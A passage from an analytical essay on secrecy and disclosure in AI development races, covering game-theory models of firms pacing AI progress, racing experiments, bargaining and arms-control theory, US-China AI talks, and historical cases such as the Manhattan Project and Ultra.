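If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point. A firm that reaches this point knows that if it stops, its rival will notice and also prefer to stop, so they don't need a contract.

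The paper then adds a delay before each firm learns that its rival has stopped. A firm that stops first falls behind while its rival, unaware, keeps raising the risk for both of them. If the delay is long enough, stopping is no longer worth it, and there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes. This is the worst equilibrium, and others in which the firms stop may still exist. If the delay is short enough, and some further conditions on risk and profits hold, the firms stop in every equilibrium. They still go past the safe point, because each would like the other to stop first, but they overshoot by less as the delay gets shorter.

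In the paper's numerical example, only extreme secrecy causes this trap. News of a stop must take more than 15 units of time to arrive on average, while a race at that level of risk would bring disaster after an average of one unit. Stopping safely together is worth 10 and racing forever is worth about 1.2, so even a small chance of getting a rival to stop justifies trying. Different numbers would give a different threshold, but a delay of a few months between companies need not prevent cooperation.

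A moderate increase in transparency can also make cooperation harder. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm fears its rival may never stop, whatever happens. In one example, a firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If news takes three units of time to arrive, rational firms can still stop together on an agreed date. If it takes one unit, they can't, because waiting for confirmation takes so little time that each firm would rather see the other stop first. If it takes half a unit, they can cooperate again, because a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow almost immediately.

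When companies distrust each other, a modest increase in openness may not help and could even hurt, while a large one might help. This result also depends on particular numbers, so it is better to treat it as a warning than as a forecast.

### Racing behind a public model

In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh then built a second model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), to find out whether companies might do this out of self-interest. In the model, each firm can choose any speed between zero and a maximum and change it at any time, while safety knowledge improves at a fixed, slower rate. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the level that safety knowledge can handle, and it would end both firms' profits.

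Firms race when the risk is low. When it is high, they can sustain a pace that matches safety, and racing at every stage is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible, even though both firms would be better off pacing.

The paper then adds a gap between internal and public models. A firm can see its rival's internal model only after a fixed lag, when the rival deploys it. Each firm can try to enforce pacing by threatening to race if it sees that the other has gone too fast, but a firm that cheats can go at full speed for the whole lag before its rival notices. If safety improves at half the maximum speed and the lag is six months, the cheating firm gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work, which its rival can't close by racing in response.

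Whether the lag destroys cooperation depends on the risk. If the risk is low, firms won't pace themselves however short the lag is, so transparency doesn't help. If the risk is high enough, they can pace themselves at any lag, because cheating is too dangerous even when nobody is watching. At intermediate risk, they can pace themselves only if the lag is short enough.

Under the paper's formula, this limit changes quickly with the rate of disaster. If we use the profit, discount and safety settings from one of its illustrations and assume a constant rate of disaster whenever capability is ahead of safety, pacing can't survive any lag at a rate of 0.5. At 0.75 it survives a lag of up to 0.27 units of time, and at 0.9 the limit is 0.61. At 1 or above, the lag doesn't matter. The units are arbitrary, but transparency matters most to companies that think the danger is real but not overwhelming.

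Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They suggest that an evaluator embedded in the company, such as METR, could track that progress. This would be a form of confidential disclosure, but the evaluator would have to tell the rival at least whether the company had kept to the agreed pace, because a report that only a government could read wouldn't give the rival that assurance.

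The model assumes that both firms know how high the risk is and agree about it, but real companies may not. If one of them thinks the danger is slight, it will want to race even if it can see everything its rival does.

Unlike the earlier race models, this one ties secrecy directly to unreleased AI models. It supports disclosure because a firm uses the information to check that its rival is keeping to a shared limit, whereas a team in *Racing to the Precipice* uses it to work out how much safety it must give up to win. Publishing a capability could serve either purpose, so its effect on a race depends partly on whether the companies have a shared limit to check.

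Other recent work doesn't address what happens when rivals can see each other's progress. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), for instance, models when self-interest might lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, but it takes the size of the leader's advantage as given.

All these models of AI races leave out some of the main arguments about disclosure. In them, no outsider examines a system and finds a fault that the developer missed, and no developer learns a safety technique or copies a training method from a competitor's publication. Leaks enter only through the modeller's advance decision about what rivals know. Some of these omissions favour secrecy and others favour openness. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, so the model understates the value of openness if openness speeds up safety research. But if publishing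 results helps rivals catch up, the models understate the cost of openness, because more races would be close.

### Races in the laboratory

Experiments can check whether people respond to a visible gap between rivals as the models predict, though most of these experiments are about patents. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested a well-known theory of patent races in which firms watch each other's progress and adjust their spending. The results gave the theory only limited support. Leaders didn't invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and the race didn't turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. Players who were level invested more near the end, but this may just reflect a general tendency to invest more as the race went on.

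Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found behaviour closer to the theory. They ran eight sessions in which each participant played ten races against randomly chosen, anonymous opponents. Players had complete information about the race. In each round, both chose no, low or high effort, with high effort costing more than three times as much as low. If both invested in a round, each gained an extra point of knowledge from the other's work. The first to accumulate enough knowledge won a prize, and players who tied shared it.

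In theory, tied players should both choose high effort. A player two or more points behind should give up, and the leader can then relax. Participants roughly followed this pattern, with tied players exerting the most effort, leaders less and followers the least. Players also wasted more money when they started tied than when one began ahead. These results support the idea that a visibly close race is the most intense and that a visible gap can calm a race down.

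The extra points let one player's progress help the other, which the AI race models don't allow. Players who had gained from each other's work in one round invested more in the next. If this carried over to AI, sharing research might speed both companies up. But the game has no safety choice, so it can't test whether the companies would also become more reckless.

Kassab and Xie also describe a 2005 experiment by Silipo in which players could choose to cooperate. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started unequal, but they stopped cooperating as they neared the finish. This fits Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's expectation that the last stage of a race is the most dangerous.

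*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) added a choice about safety and analysed the decisions of 338 people who played in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback, and the chance rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

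The results supported neither of the two main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. When the researchers looked for other patterns, they found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, with nearly twice the odds in the fullest statistical models. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to do so later.

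The result in the paper's title is weaker. Being ahead made players less likely to choose Unsafe when both had just played Safe, but this effect was only narrowly significant, and only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices. The result was also exploratory, so another experiment would need to confirm it.

The followers in this game seem to behave differently from those in the patent races, who eased off. Costs may explain the difference. In a patent race, a player who is behind has to pay for extra effort and may well lose the money. In the AI game, Unsafe development is faster and earns more immediately, so a player who is behind has little reason not to try it. AI companies probably face a mix of these incentives, since catching up takes expensive computing power but skipping a safety test saves time and money.

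Players responded strongly to their opponent's last move, which suggests that seeing a rival cut corners encourages them to do the same. That would be a reason to worry about disclosure if companies mostly saw each other's worst behaviour, and to welcome it if they could see each other's precautions. But neither Fernández Domingos and Han nor Kassab and Xie varied what players could see, and Kassab and Xie's players all had complete information. We therefore can't tell from these results whether someone who can't see an opponent's choices would assume the best or the worst. The setback in the AI game also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas in the formal models a disaster hurts everyone.

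Language models have now played the same game. According to its title, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found that frontier models adopted extreme policies in these races, while people's behaviour varied more. This is a reason to be cautious about using AI players as cheap substitutes for people in experiments on disclosure.

Players in war games can bargain, bluff and change their minds instead of just choosing between two options, which makes the games useful for finding strategies that a model's designer didn't think of. The best known is Intelligence Rising, in which participants play governments and AI companies trying to steer the development of advanced AI. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and their co-authors drew on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years, and reported that races between the players were destabilising and that cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe.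 But facilitators' impressions can't isolate the effect of secrecy. That would require running the same scenario many times, with capabilities visible to some groups of players and hidden from others.

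## Hidden capabilities and miscalculation between states

In the race models, rivals can only speed up, slow down or stop. A government that fears another country's AI can also threaten that country, sabotage its datacentres or attack it. Political scientists have long studied how hidden strength affects such confrontations. Their work gives a reason for disclosure, because states that misjudge each other's strength can miss a settlement both would prefer to a fight. It also explains why a state may hide its capabilities even when it knows that doing so could lead to a fight.

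### How hidden strength can prevent a deal

War is destructive, so two states that could foresee its result would do better to agree to that result without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops them. In his model, two states dispute a prize worth 1, such as territory, that they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize, and the fighting harms both sides.

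Suppose state A has a 0.8 chance of winning a war, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. A expects 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from fighting, so it will reject any smaller share. State B expects 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so it will let A have up to 0.9. Any division that gives A between 0.7 and 0.9 leaves both better off than a war would.

Now suppose A owes part of its strength to an AI system that B doesn't know about, and B puts A's chance of winning at 0.5. B expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from fighting and will concede at most 0.6. A still wants at least 0.7, so no deal is acceptable to both. If A could show B its true strength, both could accept any deal that gives A between 0.7 and 0.9.

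B's error prevents a deal here because it is larger than the two sides' combined losses from war. B could underestimate A's chance by up to 0.2 and still offer enough. If each side's losses were 0.2 instead of 0.1, A would accept 0.6 and B would concede up to 0.7, so they could settle despite B's mistake. Nuclear powers can therefore misjudge each other badly and still prefer a deal to all-out war. They have much less room for error when the alternative is a covert cyberattack, which would cause them far smaller losses.

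A could tell B how strong it is, but a weak state would also claim to be strong. If B believed that A's chance of winning was 0.9, it would concede the whole prize, so A would gain much by exaggerating. Fearon shows that announcements generally don't change the risk of war when they place no burden on the state making them. Burdensome actions such as mobilising troops are more convincing, because a bluffer would hesitate to take them, but they can also make war more likely.

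Fearon's example of hidden strength is the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, so they refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims about this. Japan could have explained how it planned to win, but that would have made the plan less likely to work.

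AI developers can sometimes prove their strength while giving up less, for example by publishing the solution to a famous mathematical problem that a weaker model couldn't have solved. A rival would still have to guess what this implied about military strength.

### Capabilities that stop working once rivals know

*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) studies military capabilities that depend on secrecy, which it calls clandestine capabilities. A state that reveals one may gain political influence, but its adversaries can then take countermeasures. If the state keeps the capability secret, its adversaries remain "unaware of, and unimpressed by, the real balance of power" (Green and Long, 2020). Britain's wartime codebreaking was one such capability, since Germany could have changed its ciphers if it had found out.

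In the example above, suppose A's advantage comes from a flaw its AI system has found in B's air-defence software. A can prove its strength by describing the flaw, but B will then repair it, and A's chance of winning will fall from 0.8 to 0.5. The possible deals would then give A between 0.4 and 0.6. A can expect 0.7 if it keeps the secret and fights, so it says nothing, B offers too little, and they go to war.

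If B could repair only part of the damage, A's chance of winning might fall to 0.7 instead. Deals would then give A between 0.6 and 0.8, and A would gain from disclosure if it expected to get more than 0.7. A can gain from disclosure only when it lowers A's chance of winning by less than the two sides' combined losses from fighting, which are 0.2 here.

Green and Long found that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they doubt the adversary can respond, and when they can potentially duplicate the capability, presumably because they then lose less if an adversary counters one version. In *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debated the further problem that the technology may spread. For AI, such spread may matter as much as countermeasures.

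Even a true disclosure can mislead. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes how a state might reveal part of a capability so that competitors waste money defending against something they don't fully understand. Governments therefore have reason to be suspicious of each other's announcements even when nobody is exaggerating.

AI capabilities vary a good deal by these standards. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists several military breakthroughs that AI might bring, including ways to locate nuclear submarines and to confuse an enemy with elaborate deceptions. The table adds capabilities that are more ordinary and gives a rough judgement of each.

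| AI capability | What a rival could do once it knew | Likely effect of secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Large computing capacity | Build more of its own, slowly | Wastes its value as a deterrent |
| General skill at finding software flaws | Strengthen its defences, without knowing which flaws to fix first | Mostly wastes its value as a deterrent |
| Knowledge of a particular flaw | Repair it | Preserves the capability |
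| Deceiving an enemy's sensors and analysts | Distrust the data and check it in other ways | Preserves the capability |
| Locating nuclear submarines | Hide them differently, or fear a first strike and prepare to act sooner | Preserves the capability, but leaves the rival overconfident |
| Automated AI research | Copy it or sabotage it | Protects the lead, but risks a shock when the rival finds out |

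The two rows about software flaws are the most useful for policy. A model that has found one serious flaw can probably find another, so its owner can advertise the skill while keeping each discovery secret. This meets Green and Long's first condition. Governments could disclose much about general performance without revealing flaws that a rival could quickly fix. The advantage would shrink if the rival had models good enough to find and fix most of its own flaws.

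### Inspections that reveal too much

Two states might agree to limit a dangerous capability, but each would want to know that the other was complying. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the fear of cheating can't by itself explain why such agreements are uncommon, because a state could let inspectors in. But inspectors also learn things besides whether the state is complying.

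In their model, one state can build new arms in secret and another can monitor it. Monitoring must catch cheating often enough that the first state prefers to keep the agreement. It must also reveal little enough about anything else that the second state prefers the agreement to attacking or building up its own arms. Suppose inspections need a 60% chance of catching a violation to deter it. If the inspected state can safely allow inspections with a 70% chance, any level between 60% and 70% will work, but if it becomes dangerously exposed at 40%, no agreement is possible.

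In the model, a deal is always possible when monitoring reveals nothing else of military value, however much the inspected state would gain by cheating. Inspectors would catch a violation immediately, so the other state would be no worse off than without an agreement, and both states would save the cost of an arms race.

A state may obstruct inspections that would reveal too much, and the resulting secrecy can be disastrous even when the state is hiding weakness. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Outsiders therefore couldn't confirm that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

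Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed weaknesses in its forces. The most successful arms limits of the period covered large warships, which governments could count through ordinary espionage. Coe and Vaynman found the same problem in Cold War negotiations. They note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. That figure indicates how important the cases were, but it doesn't measure how much of the arming better inspections could have prevented.

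Coe and Vaynman expected cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships, because warships are large and look different from civilian ships. AI datacentres are also large, and a foreign government can estimate their capacity without seeing what is on the computers. A model's capabilities are harder to check, as with cyber weapons, because inspectors would have to test the model and might discover which software flaws it can identify or how its developer trained it. Their paper *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* calls secrets "colocated" when they are close to the thing under inspection, as an AI developer's most valuable secrets are.

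The same model can also do both civilian and military work. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma for states, which want to curb an expensive military competition without limiting valuable civilian uses. An agreement on AI would have to distinguish a model used to find and fix flaws from one used to find flaws for an attack, even though the two models could be identical.

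Coe and Vaynman think inspections are safer when civilian firms run the inspected sites and a free press already reports on the country. If so, governments would find it easier to verify an agreement while private companies develop AI in their own datacentres than after moving the work into secret military facilities.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence that depends on states being able to see each other's progress. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to build an AI system powerful enough to dominate the others, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. The rivals have a reason to do so even if they expect the state to lose control of its AI, because the resulting disaster could harm them too.

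A rival would begin with espionage to find out what to target. It could then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often, and if that didn't work, it could openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants. Missile strikes on datacentres would come later, followed by threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists by default. They expect the threat of such attacks to be enough to make a state hold back if it knows its project is vulnerable.

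Fearon's work explains both why the threat might succeed and how it could end in an attack. Suppose A and B now divide a prize worth 1 every year, and each values next year's share at 90% of this year's, so the prize is worth 10 in total. B has a 0.5 chance of winning a war today, but this will fall to 0.2 when A finishes an AI project. A war would cost B 1, and the winner would keep the prize for good.

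- If B attacks now, it expects 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4.
- If B waits, A might let it have the entire prize this year, worth 1. From next year, B could expect only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 from a war, so A would need to give it only 0.1 a year. Those future shares are worth 0.9 today, for a total of 1.9.

B attacks even though each side knows exactly how strong the other is. A could promise to be generous later, but nothing would force it to keep its word. Disclosure here provokes the war by showing B that time is running out, so A may prefer to hide the project until it is finished. This is a stronger argument for secrecy than the fear of imitation, at least between states that are willing to attack each other.

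A could also avoid the attack by limiting the project in a way B can check. If B's chance of winning fell only to 0.45, B could expect up to 4.15 by waiting, so it would prefer a deal. News of a rival's progress is therefore much safer when it comes with evidence of a limit, as in the models of companies slowing down together.

MAIM works only if B notices the project early enough to threaten it and A believes the threat, and neither is certain. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia wouldn't tolerate military action against Serbia. Germany's leaders had been expecting "some blustering in St. Petersburg", as one of them put it in a cable, and the warning had little effect on them. A's leaders could dismiss a threat to bomb a datacentre in the same way.

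Hendrycks and colleagues are optimistic that states can learn enough about each other's AI capabilities. They point out that a spy could get into most AI companies through an unknown flaw in an iPhone or an office chat program, and that satellites would easily spot a giant government project in the desert. They also report a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests, so a state that can count a rival's chips has some idea of what the rival can build.

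This evidence is better at revealing a large project than a sudden advance. A company could switch a datacentre from serving customers to automated AI research without changing the building. New training methods can also raise performance on the same chips. Even a spy who stole all the test results might misjudge a model if the developer's tests were no longer hard enough to measure its abilities.

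Better security would make an AI project harder to see and to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to protect model weights from terrorists, but defences against insiders and hackers would also hinder a rival government's spies. The security Aschenbrenner wanted would remove much of the visibility that MAIM needs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of ballistic attack and would be dangerously unstable.

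Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that they wouldn't have to rely on spies or risk destroying datacentres that only run consumer services. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed flights over other countries' territory. They also propose AI inspectors that could examine code inside a datacentre and report only whether the project was keeping to the rules.

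If it worked, this would ease the problem Coe and Vaynman identified, because the inspector could examine a great deal while revealing almost nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues call the idea speculative. Both governments would have to trust the same software, one to protect its secrets and the other to report accurately, even though each would have a strong reason to tamper with it.

### What the United States and China have agreed

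The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons (Asia Society, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*). The two governments held no official AI talks in 2025. In September 2026, Xiao called it "remarkable" that the leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026).

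Talks between the U.S. and China on AI began again after the debut of Claude Mythos Preview alarmed officials in both capitals. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the governments quietly explored reviving talks on an emergency channel before President Trump visited Beijing in May. Trump and Xi agreed there to start a dialogue. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* (2026) reported that economic officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats before the leaders' next summit, in Washington in September.

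At the September summit, China and the United States formally established the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, but Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, called the Chinese statement "light on details".

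In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month, Bessent said they had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that he also wanted American companies to keep their lead. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that by late November neither government had explained how the military agreement would work.

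None of the announced terms requires either country to tell the other what its models can do. The incident channel addresses the narrower danger that a government mistakes a cyber incident involving AI for deliberate escalation, which Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has warned could easily happen. If a Chinese model broke into an American network by accident, China could use the channel to say so before the United States retaliated.

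The United States would still have to decide whether to believe that the attack was an accident, since a government that had ordered it would make the same claim. Fearon notes that states can build a reputation for honesty if they deal with each other often enough in similar situations. The channel will therefore be more useful in a crisis if the two governments have already used it for minor incidents and backed up their explanations with technical records.

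The proposed exchange on testing could do more to keep the two governments from misjudging their relative strength. If they test models in similar ways, they can better interpret each other's published results, and they can compare methods without revealing their best models' scores. They may have to agree on definitions first. Before the first talks, the consultant Paul Triolo predicted that the two sides would try to settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

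## Historical cases: the atomic bomb, codebreaking and the missile gap

Governments and scientists hid dangerous knowledge from rivals long before AI, and enough of their records are now open to study the results. The atomic bomb, wartime and Cold War codebreaking, and the American panic over Soviet missiles around 1960 all bear on the disputed claims about secrecy. These cases seldom prove that secrecy caused a particular outcome, because we can't observe what would have happened if different people had known the secrets. They do show how long some secrets lasted, who found out, and what the people keeping them got wrong.

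### Szilard's campaign to stop publication

In January 1939 physicists learned that neutrons could split uranium atoms. If each split released enough new neutrons, they could split more atoms in a chain reaction, which might power a reactor or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried about chain reactions since 1933 and wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on them. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, pieced the story together from letters, telegrams and interviews.

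Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was working on the same problem, and said he would cable if the Americans agreed on any restrictions. Weeks passed without a cable, so in March Joliot's team published its finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Szilard and Enrico Fermi had found the same thing at Columbia University, and Fermi reluctantly asked their journal to hold the papers back. Szilard's friends then proposed a wider scheme. Authors would still send papers to journals, to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately.

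Leading British physicists and a competing group in Washington agreed to the pact, but Joliot's team refused. They doubted that everyone would keep to it, and feared losing credit and funding to anyone who broke it. They also thought copies would reach Germany anyway, and they had probably read a news release that wrongly described their result as confirming something the Washington group had already announced. The Columbia physicists then gave up and published too.

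In April the French published an estimate that each split released three or four neutrons. The true number is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began supporting research. This is good evidence that an announcement can spur imitators, since the paper contained no design for a bomb. Withholding the paper might not have gained much time, though, because chemists in Berlin had already discovered fission and published the result.

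Szilard kept trying, but in April 1940 a US government committee still wouldn't impose any censorship, and an admiral at the meeting suggested that the scientists censor themselves. In June two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards making plutonium, a new bomb material, without seeing its connection to a bomb. After protests from as far away as Britain, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to his committee before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled everything American scientists published on the subject. German troops were overrunning France by then, and at least one leading physicist told Breit he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

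### What the withheld papers were worth

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the measurement, but a senior colleague persuaded him to keep it secret. German physicists later measured much higher absorption and chose heavy water instead of graphite, a form of carbon, but they never had enough heavy water. Weart thought that publishing the American measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

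*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) gives good reasons to doubt this. A good moderator absorbs few neutrons, and physicists measure absorption in millibarns. One German theorist calculated that a carbon reactor couldn't work above 7.8 millibarns. In January 1941 Walther Bothe measured the best German graphite at 9.2. Both sides had used an incorrect physical constant. When Park and colleagues corrected it, they got 7.7 for the German graphite, almost exactly at the limit, and 4.1 for the purest American graphite.

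The difference was mostly boron, an impurity that absorbs neutrons strongly. The German army's reviewers knew this by February 1942 but concluded that making purer carbon was practically impossible. American manufacturers had an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. Germany's graphite maker had received no American coke since January 1940, and German industry badly needed coke for steel.

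The Germans wouldn't have learned much from the secret figure either. Fermi and Anderson had measured 3.0 millibarns, almost certainly because of experimental errors, and Werner Heisenberg had already predicted the same value from theory. Confirmation might have led the Germans to look for impurities sooner, but they still wouldn't have had the coke. Louis Turner's unpublished paper on making plutonium in a reactor was probably a more valuable secret, although the Berkeley physicists had already revealed the first step of the process.

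### What rivals made of the silence

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as an army lieutenant, noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from the foreign journals he read. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union build one, as Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* recounts. The case fits Bostrom's warning that concealment can signal value. Time's *Science Hush-Hushed* (1942) even told American readers that exploration of the atom had "come to a stop" and that some technical journals had shrunk by half.

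Soviet spies then supplied details that Flerov could only guess at. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed on details of the American plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed that design. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

German physicists interned in England in 1945, by contrast, were astonished by the news of Hiroshima because they had believed they were ahead. American secrecy may therefore have helped to keep Germany complacent, even though it gave the other rival a reason to hurry once a single reader noticed it.

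German secrecy misled the Americans in turn. Many of them joined the bomb project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. But the German army had handed its uranium research to a civilian ministry in 1942 because it wouldn't help win the war soon. Bethe (2000), in *The German Uranium Project*, argued from recordings of the interned physicists that in 1945 Heisenberg still didn't know how to calculate the amount of uranium needed for a bomb. When Allied investigators discovered in late 1944 that Germany had largely dropped out of the race, the American project continued, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left because of the discovery. Better information might have prevented the race if it had come earlier.

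After the war, the basic ideas proved hard to keep secret. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official account of the project, came out in August 1945 and left out sensitive details. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* reports that physicists in Pennsylvania who had not worked on the bomb used Smyth's account as a starting point and worked out some of the secret information. Szilard had changed his emphasis by then and was prominent among the Chicago scientists who, CERN Courier reports, warned policymakers that the ideas behind the bomb couldn't be kept secret.

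### Who could check the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project told its staff only what they needed to know for their jobs. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* traces this rule to civilian scientists, who adopted it in 1940 to convince the armed forces that they could keep secrets. Szilard told the US Senate in 1945 that the rule was a mistake that had delayed the bomb. He said Americans should have realised in autumn 1940 that they could separate enough of the right kind of uranium for a bomb, but nobody was allowed to put the facts together. British scientists, who had no such rule, worked it out and told the Americans in mid-1941. Szilard thought that without the delay, the Americans would have had a bomb before the invasion of Europe. That is one critic's guess, but he also described colleagues breaking the rules to pass on useful ideas, including one behind a uranium plant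 that the army said had shortened the war by a week.

The chemist Harold Urey testified that workers at a uranium plant in Tennessee learned only through a chance visit by a Los Alamos scientist that their solutions could start an accidental chain reaction. The story is often repeated, but J. M. Googin later told Quist that the staff already knew about the danger, and that measurements showed the original equipment would have been safe. The visitor did get them to increase the safety margin.

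An even smaller group assessed a much larger risk, that an atomic explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and burn the whole planet. Edward Teller raised the possibility in 1942. Hans Bethe and a few colleagues calculated that the reaction would lose energy faster than it produced it, and the first test went ahead in July 1945. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", a classified 1946 report, reached the same conclusion but described further work as highly desirable because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support.

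The Manhattan Project physicists were right that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. But in 1954, American weapons designers overlooked a reaction in the lithium fuel of the hydrogen bomb tested as Castle Bravo. It exploded with a force of 15 megatons, about two and a half times what they had predicted, and its fallout contaminated inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. We can't know whether anyone would have caught the error if the calculations had been published openly. Still, the two cases together suggest that a small group's calculations shouldn't be trusted just because its members are brilliant.

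Hardly anyone outside the project knew enough to object. A few congressional leaders learned its purpose in 1944 and arranged money for it without debate. Vice President Harry Truman got a proper briefing only after he became president in April 1945, by which time Stalin's spies had been reporting on the bomb for years. Quist suggests that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, may also have wanted strict secrecy to prevent interference. His deputy, Kenneth Nichols, later recalled saying that a high degree of secrecy was "essential to avoid interference" with such a command. This supports the claim that secrecy concentrates power, though in this case the people who held the power gave it up when Congress transferred the project to a civilian commission in 1946. Congress kept very tight controls on the information.

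### Ultra and the price of protecting it

Ultra was the British name for intelligence from enemy messages deciphered at Bletchley Park, including those encrypted with Germany's Enigma machines. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines of its Atlantic submarines as a precaution, and Bletchley Park couldn't read their messages for about ten months. If Germany had learned that Britain was reading its messages, it could have changed its other ciphers too.

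To keep the enemy from learning that its codes had been broken, Britain gave Ultra only to selected commanders. They generally couldn't act on it unless the enemy would have another explanation for how Britain knew. Before attacking a supply convoy in the Mediterranean, for instance, the British might send a reconnaissance plane for the crew to see. Such rules must have made them miss some opportunities, but nobody can say how many.

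The secret lasted until the 1970s, roughly thirty years after the war. This secrecy had drawbacks long after Germany had stopped using the machines, because the engineers who had built Colossus, an early electronic computer for attacking another German cipher, still couldn't claim credit for it or explain openly how it worked.

Secrecy also hurt Germany. Its own specialists investigated several times whether Enigma was secure and decided that it was. An outside expert might have disagreed, but a wartime government could hardly have consulted one. The closest AI equivalent to Ultra is a specific software flaw that a model has found, rather than the model's general ability to find flaws.

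### Secrets with a measurable lifetime

It is usually impossible to say how long a secret would have lasted without a leak. Cryptography offers a few exceptions, because academics later made independently some of the discoveries that government agencies had made in secret.

Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message with a key the recipient has published, but only the recipient has the private key that decrypts it. Researchers at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented this before the academics who became famous for it. One of them, Ellis, described in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* how he proved it was possible and how his colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods.

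Differential cryptanalysis attacks a cipher by encrypting many pairs of messages that differ in a known way and using the differences between the results to work out the key. Coppersmith (1994) revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that IBM's designers already knew the technique when they created DES, which became an American national standard in 1977.

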